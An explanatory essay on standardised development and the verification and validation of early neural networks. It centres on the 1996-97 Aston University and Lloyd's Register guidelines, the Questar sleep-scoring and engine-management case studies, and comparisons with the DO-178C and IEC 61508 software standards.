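# Standardised development and the verification and validation of neural networks

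## Verification, validation and how a neural network is made

Engineers verify and validate a system before anyone relies on it. Verification checks that the system meets its specification. Validation checks that it does what its users and surroundings need, which includes asking whether the specification was right. Both are long-standing practice for conventional software, whose behaviour programmers write out as explicit instructions. A neural network is instead a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers, which its makers set by fitting the model to data. Engineers have debated since at least the 1990s how far the older checks carry over to systems built around such models. In 1996 and 1997 a joint project of Aston University and Lloyd's Register, a company that assesses the safety of ships and industrial systems, argued that a standard way of developing neural networks would make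 standard verification and validation possible too.

### Passing one check and failing the other

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind. The crew had heard warnings of windshear and came in about 20 knots fast. The aircraft's ground spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift) and thrust reversers would work only once the shock absorbers in both main landing-gear legs had compressed, a kind of condition that guards against their opening in the air. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation, Poland, 1994), the right leg touched down 770 metres past the runway threshold and the left leg nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only then. The wheel brakes, which depended on the wheels spinning fast enough, began working about four seconds later.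 The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died.

If the specification read "release the spoilers and reversers when both legs have compressed", the logic presumably met it and would pass verification, since the investigators' account describes no malfunction. But this was still a failure of validation, because the people on board needed braking as soon as the aircraft was on the runway, and the logic prevented it in a fast landing on one leg.

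The aircraft's design was only part of the cause. The investigators faulted the crew for trying to brake instead of climbing away for another attempt, and calculated that an aircraft at that speed needed more wet runway than Warsaw had. In the official finding, reproduced in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993*, they listed the design features and insufficient information in the operations manual as factors that also affected the crew's actions.

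Validation can begin before there is a system to test. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) applies verification and validation to the requirements and the design as well as to the finished system. A requirement can be clear, consistent and testable, and still describe the wrong thing. For the A320, validating the requirement would have meant asking what should happen when the aircraft is rolling on only one leg of its landing gear.

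### From engine data to a trained network

*Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, the Aston project's 1997 report by Nabney, Paven and colleagues, uses a marine engine to explain the two ways of making software. Two engineers each need a model of the engine, for example one that calculates exhaust temperature from readings such as shaft speed and fuel flow. The first engineer works out the physical processes that govern the engine, turns them into equations and writes a program that solves the equations. In principle, she could do this without a physical engine. The second gathers data from a running engine and fits a neural network to them.

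The most common network at the time was the multi-layer perceptron, which Paven (1996), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, a master's thesis from the same project, describes layer by layer. Input nodes hold the readings. Each hidden node multiplies every reading by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a curved function. The output node then takes a weighted sum of the hidden nodes' values. Leaving out some constants, the network computes

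y = Σⱼ vⱼ g( Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ )

where the x's are the readings, g is the curved function, and the w's and v's are the weights. With enough hidden nodes a formula of this shape can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function on a bounded range. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist and gives no way of finding them.

Training is the search for those weights. It needs examples with known answers: sets of readings xₙ, each with the temperature tₙ that a sensor measured at that moment. An error function reduces the misfit over all the examples to one number, often the sum of squares:

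E = Σₙ ( y(xₙ) − tₙ )²

If the network returns 410 °C where the sensor read 400 °C, that example adds 100 to E. An error of 20 °C adds 400, so large errors raise E disproportionately. An optimisation program starts from random weights, calculates which small changes would lower E, makes them and repeats. It often ends at a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves, although a better set may exist. Nabney and colleagues therefore advise running it several times from different starting weights.

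A low error on the training examples does not show that a network has learned the engine's behaviour, because sensors are imprecise. Paven writes each measured value as t = h(x) + ε, where h is the engine's true behaviour and ε is noise. The network should reproduce h and ignore ε, but a network with many weights and few examples can fit the noise as well, which is called overfitting. Paven illustrates this with two curves: as training continues, the error on the training data keeps falling, while the error on separate data falls to a minimum and then rises. Using a simpler network or more data reduces the risk. Rising error on separate data is a more reliable sign of overfitting than a perfect fit to the training data. Nabney and colleagues held in 1997 that a perfect fit meant the network had overfitted, but they based that view on small networks.

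Generalisation is how well a trained network performs on data it was not trained on. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), adds the condition that the unseen data come from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose the second engineer recorded the engine only between half load and full load. The training then did not constrain the network's answers at a tenth of full load, and they may be wildly wrong. Gaps can also lie inside the recorded range. Nabney and colleagues therefore judge reliability by how densely the training examples lie around a new reading. The network may be less reliable for a reading halfway between two distant examples than for one just beyond the edge of a dense cluster.

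Developers usually divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights, the validation set to choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of hidden layers, and the test set to measure the performance of the resulting network. The test set has to be independent of the training set. Engine readings taken a second apart are almost identical, so a random split would put near-copies in both sets, and it is better to hold back whole voyages for testing. The test set also has to be kept out of the choice between candidate networks, because the network that scores best out of twenty on the validation set may owe part of its score to luck with that set.

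The term "validation set" can mislead, because developers use the set to build the network, whereas validation means judging whether the finished system serves its purpose. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA, the American medical regulator, advises manufacturers not to use "validation" for training and tuning when they apply to market a device. It keeps the word for objective evidence that "the particular requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled". *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from IMDRF, an international forum of medical-device regulators, has the same definition and a similar warning. Paven uses the word differently again, since his "model validation" stage includes checking compliance with the requirements specification, which is verification.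 In the engine example, a network could predict the present exhaust temperature almost perfectly on the validation set and still fail validation, because the crew needed ten minutes' notice of a rise.

### What each engineer can hand to an assessor

The first engineer can hand over her equations, the physical reasoning behind them, the source code and her test results. An assessor who doubts a predicted temperature can trace it to a statement about heat or pressure and dispute that statement. The second engineer can hand over his data, records of how he collected and divided them, the training software, the weights and his test results. The weights are the only part of the model specific to this engine, and they are far harder to interpret than source code.

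| | Equations and a program | Network fitted to engine data |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the behaviour | Physical laws that the engineer selected | Examples recorded from an engine |
| What an assessor can read | Derivations and source code | Data, records of training, training software |
| What an assessor can hardly read | Machine code | Weights |
| Main ground for confidence | Review of the reasoning, with tests | Error measured on independent data |

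Nabney and colleagues conclude that assessors must evaluate a neural network statistically, by estimating how often it errs and by how much. They see a possible advantage in this, since engineers typically argue for safety by limiting the probability of failure. They also admit that the two approaches overlap in practice. The first engineer will nearly always need measurements from a real engine to calibrate her equations, and the second may write conventional code to prepare his data.

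Nabney and colleagues liken the software that trains and runs a network to a compiler, which translates source code into the machine code that a processor executes. Training then corresponds to compilation, and the weights correspond to machine code. The comparison helps to identify a part of the learned system that is ordinary software. This part stays the same from one application to the next, and assessors can examine it with their existing methods. Writing in 1997 about two simple types of network, Nabney and colleagues expected training software to be easier to assess than a real compiler because it was comparatively small.

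The comparison also makes the unreadable weights less of a concern, since assessors of conventional software can concentrate on the source code and the compiler without reading the machine code line by line. In a learned system, the data at least partly replace the source code, and Nabney and colleagues want developers to control the data as strictly as any other project document.

Training a neural network differs from compiling a program in how correctness can be checked. The definition of a programming language fixes what each line of source code means, so an engineer can check whether the machine code preserves that meaning. No comparable definition fixes what ten thousand engine readings imply for a reading that is not among them. Even fault-free training software can produce a bad network if the data are unrepresentative.

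### Evidence and the safety case

Suppose a shipowner wants the second engineer's network to warn the crew of overheating. An assessor first needs its intended function, which is a statement of what the system has to do, specific enough to tell success from failure. For example, the function could be to predict the exhaust temperature ten minutes ahead, to within 10 °C, in 99 cases out of 100. Requiring the network only to predict the temperature "accurately" would be too vague.

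The assessor also needs the operating domain, the stated conditions under which the system must work. For the engine, these might be loads from 30 to 100 per cent, seawater from 0 to 32 °C and two named fuels. EASA defines the domain of a learned component by the range and distribution of each operating parameter, and allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. At low load, for example, the engine may run only within a narrow band of shaft speeds.

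Process evidence concerns how the engineer developed the system, and includes the plan, the log of data collection, the minutes of reviews and the random seeds needed to repeat each training run. Product evidence concerns the finished system, for example its measured error at each load. Nabney and colleagues regard neither as sufficient alone, and the engine example supports their view. The engineer could keep complete records and still produce a poor network. An excellent test result can come from a test set that overlapped with the training data, and an assessor would discover the overlap in the records. Paven reports that the quality criteria in Lloyd's Register's own software assurance work chiefly concerned process.

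A safety case brings the evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The main claim for the engine might be that overheating will go unnoticed less than once in a stated number of running hours. The engineer could support this claim with test results from the whole operating domain, a monitor that flags readings unlike the training data, and a separate alarm that sounds at a fixed temperature whatever the network predicts. If the owner moves the network to another type of engine, he needs a new safety case, even though the network's weights are unchanged.

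### Standards that prescribe steps and standards that set goals

A technical standard is a published document that sets agreed requirements or methods for a kind of product or work. Committees write most standards under bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and their members come largely from the industries concerned. When EASA issued its guidance, a joint working group of EUROCAE and SAE, two aviation and engineering bodies, was preparing a standard for machine learning.

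Standards are generally voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. The FDA encourages manufacturers to use standards it recognises, and sometimes requires them. In February 2024 it issued a rule, effective 2 February 2026, that incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management, into the American regulations for medical devices.

A prescriptive standard sets out the steps a developer must follow. For the marine engine, it might require ten training runs from different random starts, a fifth of all voyages held back for testing, and a report in a fixed format. A goal-based standard states what the developer has to show, for instance that the network stays within its error limit throughout the operating domain, and leaves the method open. Prescribed steps are easy to check and produce comparable records across projects. However, they become outdated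 when the techniques they name do, and a developer can follow all of them and still end up with a bad network. Goals allow developers to use better techniques but make assessment harder, because the assessor has to decide whether each argument is good enough, and two competent assessors may disagree.

Many documents lie between the two. EASA's guidance, for example, sets objectives and, where practicable, adds means of meeting them. The Aston project favoured goals. Paven preferred principles of assessment to narrow rules, and Nabney and colleagues stress that their guidelines "are not prescriptive" and in general mandate no particular development method. They cite as a precedent the 1994 guidelines of MISRA, a motor-industry body, which do not name a preferred method for assessing the stability of a control system. A standardised development method is a published set of stages, tasks and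 records that every project of a kind follows. Leaving the choice of techniques open complicates this idea, because two teams that share the same stages but choose their own techniques will give an assessor different evidence under the same headings.

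## The argument of 1996 and 1997 and the two applications behind it

### Why Lloyd's Register wanted guidelines

Lloyd's Register had offered certification since 1760, and by the 1990s it also assessed software. According to Paven, the company expected neural networks to spread into safety-related systems within a few years. It saw a new market in assessing them, with an advantage for the first assessor. But if a network it had certified failed under the certified conditions, its reputation would suffer and it might be liable. Its usual methods did not fully cover software without a rigorous specification, and its staff did not know the technology, so it commissioned Aston's Neural Computing Research Group to develop new methods.

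The project was to last three years, and Paven's thesis came from the first year's work. His task was to draft guidelines for Lloyd's Register's software assessors, who were not neural network specialists. The guidelines stayed confidential, but Paven published the good-practice rules from which he had derived them. Nabney and three colleagues reported the initial results in 1997. Two of them, Eldridge and Lee, worked for Lloyd's Register, which hoped to sell the assessments that the paper argued were practical.

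The guidelines covered feed-forward networks, in which values pass from input to output without looping back. They dealt with regression, in which the network predicts a number, such as an exhaust temperature, and classification, in which it assigns a reading to one of a few classes, such as a healthy or a faulty bearing. The project considered both the multi-layer perceptron and the radial basis function network, in which each hidden node responds strongly only to readings close to a stored centre. If no node responds much, the reading is unlike the training data and the prediction is unreliable.

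Nabney and colleagues estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of applications in process modelling, monitoring and control were of this type. They left out special hardware and networks that act as controllers. Paven also excluded recurrent networks, which contain loops, and networks that keep learning after installation, because nobody had yet solved the problems of assessing them.

### The six-stage life cycle

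A life cycle is the sequence of stages that developers take a system through. Nabney and colleagues based theirs on the life cycle of conventional software and changed it for three reasons. Developers of a neural network cannot write a precise functional specification at the start, they must do extra work on the data, and they have to repeat stages as they learn what the network can achieve. The last column below draws on Paven's rules.

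| Stage | Work | What an assessor can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | State the aims and how to measure success | Accuracy limits, tolerable failure rates, input ranges |
| Data collection | Sample the system; gather expert knowledge and the costs of errors | Origin of the data and conditions of collection |
| Preliminary data analysis | Plot the data, handle missing and corrupt values, choose inputs | A report of the analysis, with reasons for discarding data |
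| Model development | Train simple models as benchmarks, then more complex ones | Settings, starting weights, comparison of the models |
| Integration | Connect the network to other software | Tests of each interface |
| Operation and maintenance | Keep checking the network and retrain it when necessary | Monitoring results and a record of each version |

Collecting and preparing data can take up to 40 per cent of development time. Developers may also have to return to an earlier stage, for instance because the network needs more data. Both teams in the case studies began with a quick pass through the whole cycle to find out whether their idea would work.

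This looping complicates verification, which needs a specification to check against. As a compromise, Nabney and colleagues suggest that developers derive minimum performance limits from safety and cost arguments at the start, then make the specification more precise after the feasibility stage. They add that developers often omit this later revision. Paven's version of the life cycle has seven stages because it makes model validation a separate stage between model development and integration.

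### Rules of good practice

Paven's first rule is to avoid a neural network where an efficient conventional algorithm would do. If no such algorithm exists, developers should try a linear model before a network, because a simpler solution is easier to prove correct. Where a network is justified, the specification should set numerical error limits, which may vary with the danger. In one of Paven's examples, the uncertainty must not exceed 1 per cent of the predicted value above 100 °C, but may reach 5 per cent elsewhere.

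Many rules concern records. Developers should keep the data under document control, so that every change is recorded and every version remains available. They should also record the training settings and the random seeds, which are the numbers a computer uses to generate the random starting weights and divide the data at random. Without the seeds, another engineer who repeated the training would probably get a somewhat different network.

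The data also have to represent the conditions of use, which is much harder to check. Paven shows why by dividing the range of each input into ten intervals. With one input, ten examples could fill every interval, but two inputs give 100 boxes to fill and ten inputs give 10¹⁰. Paven describes ten inputs as common in real problems, yet a typical training set of the time held fewer than 10,000 examples, so nearly all the boxes must stay empty. Many of these correspond to impossible states of the system, so an assessor has to judge which empty boxes matter. Discarding unusual examples is also risky, because what looks like a measurement error may be a record of a rare fault.

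Developers should not use the test data before the testing stage. If the network fails, Paven advises completing the tests and using the full diagnosis to decide which stage to return to. After that, the team needs fresh test data, because the old test results have influenced the design.

Nabney and colleagues particularly emphasise testing assumptions. For example, training with the sum of squared errors normally goes with the assumption that the noise follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same spread everywhere. If an exhaust sensor is noisier at high load, that assumption is false. An engineer can check this by taking several readings under the same conditions or by plotting the network's errors against load.

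False assumptions about noise also distort error bars, which mark the interval around a prediction that should contain the true value with a stated probability. Error bars extending two standard deviations on either side should contain about 95 per cent of the measured values, and an assessor can check this by counting.

Paven wanted to use error bars to calculate how often a network would miss a dangerous condition. In his scheme, the system raises an alarm if any part of the error bars reaches into the failure range. It misses a failure when the error bars lie wholly in the safe range but the true value does not. For N representative readings, the estimated rate of missed failures is

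P ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of a missed failure at reading i. It is zero wherever the error bars trigger the alarm.

Suppose an engine suffers damage above 530 °C and the network predicts 500 °C with a standard deviation of 10 °C. The error bars run from 480 to 520 °C, so there is no alarm. If the noise is Gaussian, the chance that the true temperature exceeds 530 °C is about 0.13 per cent. If the real standard deviation is 15 °C, the chance is about 2.3 per cent, roughly 17 times higher. The method needs only input readings, not measured temperatures, so an engineer can apply it to any number of them. More readings make the average more precise, but they cannot correct error bars that are wrong.

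Some of the rules had little evidence behind them. Paven recommends committees of different networks that vote on the answer, and cites an experiment by Partridge and Yates, who trained 500 networks on a classification problem and selected the best 15, all multi-layer perceptrons. When they replaced the best five with radial basis function networks, the average individual score fell from 97.90 to 95.08 per cent, but the majority-vote score rose from 98.48 to 98.51 per cent, a gain of three correct answers in 10,000 on one problem. Nabney and colleagues admit that for some of their guidelines an assessor can check only that developers followed accepted rules of thumb, which they consider inadequate for the most critical systems.

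### Questar, a system that scores sleep

The first case study was Questar, a commercial product that Oxford University had developed with the company Oxford Instruments to help clinicians detect sleep disorders. It analysed an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Traditionally, a specialist assigned each 30 seconds of the recording to one of six states, from wakefulness to the deepest sleep, and drew the result as a chart called a hypnogram. This took about an hour for one night's recording and could miss awakenings that lasted only a few seconds. Questar scored every second and took ten seconds to score a whole night.

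According to Paven, the software first summarised each second of EEG as a few coefficients. One network, with ten inputs and six hidden nodes, then classified normal recordings, and another, with three inputs, classified recordings disturbed by muscle activity. A third network chose between them. The outputs were the probabilities of wakefulness, rapid-eye-movement sleep and the deepest sleep. The software converted these to a single wakefulness score between −1 and 1, the format clinicians preferred. The network-related code came to about 700 lines.

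The two accounts differ on the type of network. Paven describes multi-layer perceptrons and explains that radial basis function networks were too slow, whereas Nabney and colleagues write that Questar used radial basis function networks. Paven gives more detail and a reason for the choice, so that account is probably correct.

The assessors praised the Oxford team for searching systematically for a suitable network size and for keeping script files and starting weights so that others could repeat the experiments. They also praised the team for comparing Questar's results with hypnograms on 7,200 test samples and for trying the system under clinical conditions. Questar's scores correlated with those of each of two human experts.

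If each sample was one second long, the 7,200 samples cover only two hours of sleep, and neighbouring seconds of an EEG resemble each other, so the samples are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The human standard is also imprecise, and Paven reports that two clinicians were considered to agree very well if they agreed 80 per cent of the time. Comparing Questar's results with hand-scored charts can therefore show that it scores sleep much as an expert does, but can hardly show that it is more accurate.

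The records were weaker than the testing. The team wrote a functional specification early but set performance targets only at the end of the project, and the main developer told the assessors that the specification had not been used much. Nobody had written down who the users were or what the system's scope was. The developers had consulted clinicians about how to present the results, but had not documented these reviews or asked the clinicians how serious each kind of misclassification would be.

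An undocumented decision can mislead an assessor, as one example shows. The Oxford team trained the networks on equal numbers of examples from each state, although a sleeper does not spend equal time in each. This shifts the output probabilities, which developers normally correct afterwards with Bayes' theorem. The team had not done so and gave the assessors an acceptable reason, but an assessor with only the documents would have seen an error.

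The assessors also questioned the data. Paven reports that the training recordings all came from young, healthy women, because the team relied on existing knowledge that age, sex and health do not alter the relevant features of an EEG. He accepted this, but the assumption matters a great deal in a product for people with suspected sleep disorders. The team also had not examined whether different types of EEG recorder gave different measurements.

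Two defects concerned the network's behaviour. The error bars did not generalise, so they could not reliably show when a prediction was doubtful. Questar also tended to classify unfamiliar data as wakefulness, and nothing in the product monitored for such data. An unusual signal could therefore look like a brief awakening, which is one of the things clinicians look for. Paven argued that the team should have treated Questar as safety-critical, since people with sleep disorders are often drowsy by day and some drive.

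### The engine management prototype

The second application was at an early stage of development by Aston University and a manufacturer of engine management systems, which Paven names as SAGEM. Car engines typically use look-up tables to set the ignition timing and the amount of fuel from variables such as load, speed and temperature. Engineers fill the tables by adjusting a real engine until it runs well at each setting. They usually divide each variable into 16 bands, so a table with three variables has 4,096 cells, and their experiments fill only a small part of it. The system estimates the remaining values by drawing straight lines between the known ones, which leaves abrupt changes of slope. The Aston team wanted to replace this interpolation with a neural network, and had shown on part of the problem that this was feasible.

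Nabney and colleagues found that the prototype conformed well to the guidelines for its stage of development, but they reported three weaknesses, including incomplete performance requirements and unranked objectives. An engine setting is a compromise between power, emissions, fuel economy and ease of driving, and training needs a single error function that weighs them against each other. Without a ranking, an assessor cannot tell whether the team trained the network for the right compromise.

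The team's findings about the data were scattered through notebooks, and the assessors had difficulty tracing features of the design back to requirements. The third weakness was that the team had assumed Gaussian noise with a constant spread, without checking this or examining how much the network depended on it. The assessors praised the thorough work on error bars, but these could have the wrong width if the noise assumption is false.

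### How far two case studies can carry the conclusion

Nabney and colleagues concluded that developers who work methodically and test properly should be able to verify and validate a neural network about as effectively as conventional software. Paven had been slightly more optimistic, expecting the result to be "at least" comparable. He also called formal proof of a network's correctness generally impossible, whereas the later report calls it generally impractical.

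The case studies do support a more modest conclusion, that software assessors working with neural network specialists could apply the guidelines to real projects and find specific faults. A good average test score would have hidden some of these faults, such as Questar's treatment of unfamiliar data. Both projects also had vague specifications, poor documentation and untested assumptions.

The comparison with conventional software is much less well supported. The assessors did not examine a conventional program alongside the two networks, and they reported no figures for failures in service. Neither team had followed the guidelines from start to finish. The Oxford team had developed Questar independently of the guidelines, and the engine project had not got beyond the feasibility stage. The two cases therefore tested a method of assessment, but did not show whether a standard method of development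 produces better networks or makes them easier to verify.

The choice of cases also favoured a good result. Nabney and colleagues describe the lead engineers as two of the leading neural network developers in Britain, and one of the projects came from Aston itself. Both engineers found the assessment useful and convincing, which Nabney and colleagues took as a sign that the technical community would accept it widely. But less expert developers might have found the assessment much harder to satisfy.

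Nabney and colleagues expected the gaps in specification and documentation to be temporary. They blamed the lack of standards, the academic background of many developers, and the fact that nobody can predict a network's performance before training it. Standards and experience could remedy the first two causes, but the third would remain in a mature industry because it comes from the way networks are made.

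### The case for a standard method

Nabney and colleagues compared the state of neural networks with the early days of conventional software and gave three reasons for standardisation. Guidelines would make the technology accessible to more developers. A systematic method would make development easier to control, and better control usually brings higher dependability. A standard way of developing networks would also make it possible to standardise verification and validation.

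Paven had made the same three points in the conclusion of his thesis, with fewer reservations. He called better control "synonymous with" higher dependability, while the 1997 report inserts "(usually)". He also added to the point about standard verification that neural systems could probably be verified as stringently as conventional software. The report replaces this with a warning that complete standardisation is "not completely achievable (even for conventional software)", but is a goal to aim for. Both texts draw on the same two case studies, so the change probably came from more cautious judgement rather than new evidence.

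The argument combines the second and third motivations and can be set out as four premises:

1. Projects that follow a common method produce common records.
2. Common records allow assessors to make common checks.
3. Passing the common checks is comparable evidence from one project to the next.
4. Controlled development makes a more dependable product.

If the first three hold, assessors can standardise much of their work. But all three could hold even if control did nothing for dependability, and assessors would then learn little about safety from their orderly procedure.

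The claim that a common method yields common records is plausible as long as "common" refers to the type of document. A standard can require every team to write a specification, but Questar's specification contained no numerical targets for accuracy or speed. Records would have similar contents only if the standard stated what each document must include. Nabney and colleagues noted that no such standard existed for a neural network specification, and Paven's list of minimum contents was a first attempt to supply one.

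When projects keep common records, an assessor can make some of the same checks in each, such as confirming that the team recorded its random seeds or that no example occurs in both the training and the test data. Checking whether the data represent the conditions of use is harder, and Nabney and colleagues concede that few objective tests exist for it. This check also differs between projects, even when the checklist heading is the same. An assessor of Questar needed to know about EEG recorders, while an assessor of the engine prototype needed to know about fuel and ignition.

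It is harder still to make a pass mean the same in different projects. Both case studies would pass a check that required developers to calculate error bars. But Questar's error bars proved unreliable on new data, and the engine prototype's rested on an untested assumption. A stricter check could require 95 per cent of new measurements to fall within the error bars, but the result would then depend on where the measurements came from. A test on familiar recorders would be easier to pass than one on unfamiliar recorders.

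The project offered no measurements to show that more control over development causes a product to be more dependable. Showing this would require comparing products developed under more and less control, and conventional software is the obvious place to look for such a comparison.

### Four things a verification standard could fix

"Standardised verification" can mean a standard set of activities, of measures, of pass marks, or of conclusions about how much confidence a pass justifies.

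Activities are the easiest to standardise. A standard can require every team to test the network on independent data, compare it with a linear model and examine its assumptions about noise. The Aston guidelines dealt mainly with activities. Assessors can easily agree on whether a team carried out an activity, though they may disagree on how well the team did it.

A standard can also prescribe measures. Paven recommends a normalised error, which divides the network's squared errors by the errors that would result from always predicting the average:

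E_rel = Σₙ ( y(xₙ) − tₙ )² / Σₙ ( t̄ − tₙ )²

Here t̄ is the average of the measured values. A perfect network scores 0, and one that always predicts the average scores 1. Unlike the sum of squares, the score does not grow with the number of examples, but it depends on how varied they are. For example, a network with a typical error of 5 °C would score 25/2,500, or 0.01, on voyages where the exhaust temperature has a standard deviation of 50 °C. On steadier voyages with a standard deviation of 10 °C, it would score 25/100, or 0.25. The network is equally accurate in both cases, so a standard would have to specify the kind of data as well as the formula to make scores comparable.

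Pass marks depend on the consequences of an error. A 5 per cent error may be harmless in a display of fuel economy but unacceptable in an overheating alarm. A committee could agree on a pass mark for exhaust temperature alarms on ships, where the engines and dangers are similar, but the same number would not be meaningful for sleep scoring. A more general standard could prescribe how to derive a pass mark from the severity of a failure. Nabney and colleagues planned to investigate this through safety integrity levels, the grades that safety standards use to set stricter requirements for systems whose failure would be more serious.

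How much confidence a pass justifies is the hardest thing to specify in advance. It depends on how many independent examples the test contained, how closely they matched later use, and how many networks the team tried before choosing one, so two networks that reach the same pass mark on the same measure can deserve very different degrees of trust. A standard can prescribe how to calculate the uncertainty that comes from sample size, but whether the sample is a fair one, for example whether healthy volunteers represent future patients, has to be judged for each application.

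Nabney and colleagues said that standardised verification was only partly achievable, but did not say which of the four they meant. They may have meant that assessors share activities and some measures, and argue for the rest case by case, which would fit their own work.

### Work that followed, 1997 to 2007

In its second year, the project concentrated on data. Fischer (1997), in a master's thesis with the same title as Paven's, aimed to give assessors better tests of the noise model, the size of the data set and its coverage. One method is to plot the differences between predictions and measurements and compare their distribution with a Gaussian. Fischer compared the plots of a well-trained network with those of an undertrained network and one working outside its data. He also warned that there would not always be clear rules for judging data quality, which limits how far common records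 can lead to common checks. He revised the guidelines and considered how to build a safety case for a neural network. The thesis contains no new case study for scheduling reasons.

In 1999 Rodvold presented a software development process model for neural networks in critical applications. Senyard, Kazmierczak and Sterling argued in 2003 that developers built many networks by trial and error, which made successes difficult to repeat. They wrote that such methods were repeatable only in organisations with experienced people and a culture of disciplined practice. Their argument supports the Aston case for a standard method. It also suggests another explanation for the good work in the two case studies, since both teams had experienced people.

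Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002) addressed the same problem at NASA in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, a collaboration between the Dryden and Ames research centres. NASA was interested in flight controllers that could adapt to damage such as a stuck or broken rudder. Its researchers wrote a process guide that dealt first with networks trained before flight, which they regarded as groundwork for networks that keep learning during flight. Paven had excluded this second type. By 2007 the IEEE Computer Society had published a book-length guide, *Guidance for the verification and validation of neural networks*.

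In *Establishing safety criteria for artificial neural networks*, Kurd and Kelly (2003), at the University of York, turned from the development process to the network itself and proposed safety requirements for its behaviour. They aimed to justify a network's safety by what it could and could not do, as well as by how well it scored. In *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*, Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007) observed that many existing techniques improved performance without providing the assurance that certification required. As a result, safety-related systems typically used networks only to give advice.

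Kurd and Kelly proposed using networks that represent knowledge in a form people can interpret, and managing that knowledge through its own safety life cycle. An assessor could then examine the content of a network, which is hardly possible from the weights of an ordinary multi-layer perceptron. They acknowledged that it was difficult to keep the network's behaviour within limits that a safety argument could defend while still letting it adapt and generalise well enough to be worth using.

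## Whether a standard process makes conventional software dependable

Nabney and colleagues assume that controlled development makes a product more dependable. Civil aviation is the best place to test this assumption, because developers of airborne software have worked to successive editions of one standard since 1982.

### How DO-178C works

Software first entered civil aircraft in the 1970s, but the existing regulations were for hardware and did not fit it. In 1980 RTCA, an American aviation standards body, formed a committee of manufacturers, academics, aircraft customers and certifiers to write guidelines, which it published as DO-178 in 1982. The 1992 revision, DO-178B, became the working standard for civil aircraft worldwide, according to the US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). The current edition, DO-178C, published in December 2011, kept the same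 levels and coverage rules, so evidence about DO-178B is still relevant.

Regulators certify airborne software as part of an aircraft, not by itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts conformance with DO-178C as a way to show that the software complies with its regulations. A separate safety analysis of the aircraft first determines how serious a software failure could be. That severity sets the software's level, which determines how much the developers have to do.

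| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | Decision |
| C | Major | Statement |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?* explains that the standard sets objectives for each part of the work, describes activities that meet them and lists the records that serve as evidence. One objective is to review the software requirements against the functional, performance and safety requirements of the whole system. *Decision Point* (Budden, 2003), an article for avionics developers, tabulates the records for each level. Levels A to D need plans, requirements, source code, test results and problem reports. Levels A to C also need written rules for requirements, design and coding. At the higher levels, people other than the developers must check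 more of the work.

Developers must also be able to trace each requirement down to code and tests. For example, a high-level software requirement for an aircraft's engine overheating warning might be to sound an alarm if the engine is running and either the temperature is above its limit or the temperature sensor has failed. A low-level requirement specifies the signals involved, a line of code combines them, and tests check the result. Developers can trace downwards to find any requirement that nobody has implemented or tested, and upwards from the code to find any function that nobody asked for.

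Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests have exercised. This measure is structural coverage. The standard demands complete coverage at Levels A, B and C but defines it more strictly at each higher level, as *Detecting Bugs in Safety-Critical Code*, an article from the programming publication Dr. Dobb's, sets out. In the example, the code contains one decision made of three conditions:

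alarm = running AND (hot OR sensor failed)

Statement coverage means that the tests execute every line, and a single test that sounds the alarm may achieve this. Decision coverage means that the whole expression comes out both true and false, which takes two tests. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) means that the tests show each condition changing the outcome while the other conditions stay the same. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough:

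| Test | Running | Hot | Sensor failed | Expected alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the engine is running, tests 1 and 3 only in the temperature, and tests 3 and 4 only in the state of the sensor. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC may need as few as 11 tests.

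Suppose a programmer has reversed the sensor signal, so that the code treats a working sensor as a failed one. Tests 1 and 2 still pass, although they achieve full decision coverage. In test 3 the alarm sounds when it should not, and in test 4 it fails to sound, so MC/DC exposes the fault. Suppose instead that the code implements the requirement correctly, but the requirement omits that the alarm should also sound when the oil pressure drops. The code then has no condition for oil pressure, and all four tests pass with complete coverage.

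### Integrity levels in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in many industries. It grades safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, the type of grading that Nabney and colleagues planned to investigate. A SIL limits how often the safety function may fail, whereas a DO-178C level describes how bad a failure would be. At SIL 2, a function in continuous operation may have between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour. The upper limit is one failure in a million hours, or about 114 years. Each higher level cuts the permitted rate by a factor of ten.

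Engineers can often estimate such rates for hardware from how often similar parts have failed. Measuring them for software is rarely practical, because of the statistics of testing. The requirements for software therefore mostly concern how it is developed rather than its properties, as the textbook chapter *The Use of Formal Methods* points out. IEC 61508 recommends particular techniques, with more demanding ones at higher levels. When a supplier describes software as "SIL 3", this usually means that the developers used the techniques recommended for SIL 3, not that anyone has observed the corresponding failure rate.

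### The case for the standards

The National Research Council's committee reported in 2007 that software had played a part in only a handful of aviation incidents, and that many people in the industry credited the DO-178B standard for this record.

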